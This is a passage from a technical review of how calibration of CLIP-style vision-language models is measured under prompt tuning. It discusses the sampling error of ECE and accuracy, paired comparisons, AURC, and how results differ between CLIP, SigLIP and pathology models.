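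The choice of measure can also reverse a result. TCPT lowers MaPLe's average ECE on the trained classes of these datasets from 3.29 to 2.78 but raises its adaptive error from 2.64 to 2.80.

### Chance

A test set is a sample, so accuracy on it has a sampling error. For *n* images and accuracy *a*, the standard error is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{n}}$$

At 50% accuracy on ImageNet-A's 7,500 images, the standard error of accuracy is about 0.6 points. ECE counts deviations in both directions as error, so its expected value is above zero even for a perfectly calibrated model. In a bin of 375 images with 80% confidence, for example, such a model's accuracy will typically be one or two points above or below 80%. The next table gives estimates of a perfectly calibrated model's expected ECE with 20 equally filled bins, assuming that confidence is spread evenly from 0 to 100%.

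| Test set | Images | Standard error of accuracy, zero-shot ViT-B/16 | Expected ECE of a perfectly calibrated model |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-A | 7,500 | 0.6 | 1.6 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 10,000 | 0.5 | 1.4 |
| ImageNet-R | 30,000 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 50,889 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

Using ten bins would lower the minimum by about 30%, and so would a model whose confidence is mostly very high or very low. The bias matters little for TPT, because its calibration errors mostly have the same sign and the noise in different bins largely cancels. It matters more for the best results, such as M-PFT's ECE of 1.52 on ImageNet-V2. That is close to what a perfectly calibrated model might show, so the test could hardly detect a further improvement.

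Two methods tested on the same images can be compared more precisely than these standard errors suggest, because images that both get right or both get wrong don't affect the difference. Let *d* be the share of images that exactly one of the methods gets right, and δ the difference in accuracy. Then

$$\text{SE}_{\text{paired}} = \sqrt{\frac{d - \delta^2}{n}}$$

On ImageNet-A, Jiang and colleagues found that TPT changed ViT-B/16's prediction on 17% of the images and raised accuracy by 4.2 points. Only those images can be right with one method and wrong with the other, so the standard error of the gain is at most 0.5 points, compared with 0.8 if the methods had been tested on separate samples of images. For two similar methods that differed on only 5% of images, the standard error would be below 0.3. There is no such simple formula for a difference in ECE, but researchers can estimate its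 standard error by repeatedly resampling the test images and recomputing both methods' ECE on each sample. Both calculations need results for individual images, which the averages in published tables don't provide.

The standard deviations that papers report don't show how much the results depend on the choice of test images. Yoon and colleagues repeated their tests with three random seeds and found that ECE on the shifted sets varied by 0.08 to 0.22 points. The repeated runs capture variation from the random crops in TPT, but they all used the same test images.

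### Sorting right answers from wrong ones

Even a perfect ECE doesn't mean that confidence can identify mistakes. AURC, the measure of ranking that Han and Hwang report, captures this better but also depends on accuracy. With an overall error rate *r*, a random ranking has an expected AURC of *r*, and a ranking that puts every correct answer first has approximately

$$\text{AURC}_{\text{best}} = r + (1-r)\ln(1-r)$$

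The position between these two values shows how well confidence ranks the answers. Zero-shot ResNet-50 gets 77% of the way from random to perfect on ImageNet-R, 66% on ImageNet-V2 and 62% on ImageNet-Sketch, but only 26% on ImageNet-A. Lowering the model's confidence on ImageNet-A could greatly reduce its ECE and still leave a user with little idea which answers to check.

TPT improves ResNet-50's AURC (multiplied by 1,000) on ImageNet-A from 696 to 672. After adjusting for TPT's higher accuracy, however, its ranking of predictions by confidence gets slightly worse, falling from 27% to 23% of the way to perfect, while D-TPT's stays at 27%. The same calculation isn't possible for ViT-B/16, because Han and Hwang's appendix repeats the adaptive ECE values where the AURC values for individual shifted sets should be.

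### The models behind the results

Nearly all the calibration results for prompt learning on the shifted sets come from two of OpenAI's 2021 CLIP models, ViT-B/16 and ResNet-50. Fillioux and colleagues add results for test-time tuning on the larger ViT-L/14. The results for TCPT and M-PFT cover only one prompt method, MaPLe, on one encoder.

Sharifdeen and colleagues also tested TCPT and Penalty on PLIP and QuiltNet, two CLIP-style models for microscope images of tissue. Average ECE fell from 11.12 to 7.09 with TCPT and to 7.11 with Penalty, which had made MaPLe's calibration worse on the shifted sets.

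Ahamed and colleagues compared CLIP with SigLIP, whose training treats each image-text pair separately. Their comparison covers new classes in ten ordinary datasets. The tuned results are averages over nine prompt methods:

| ECE on new classes | CLIP | SigLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 4.65 | 3.22 |
| Trained prompt, no calibration loss | 5.98 | 4.31 |
| With TCPT | 4.21 | 4.30 |
| With M-PFT | 3.86 | 3.69 |

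Both losses bring the average below the zero-shot level with CLIP, but neither does with SigLIP, where TCPT's improvement almost disappears. The test changes the classes but not the type of image, so it can't show how SigLIP would behave on sketches. It does show that a calibration gain measured on CLIP may not carry over to a newer model, even on the same datasets.
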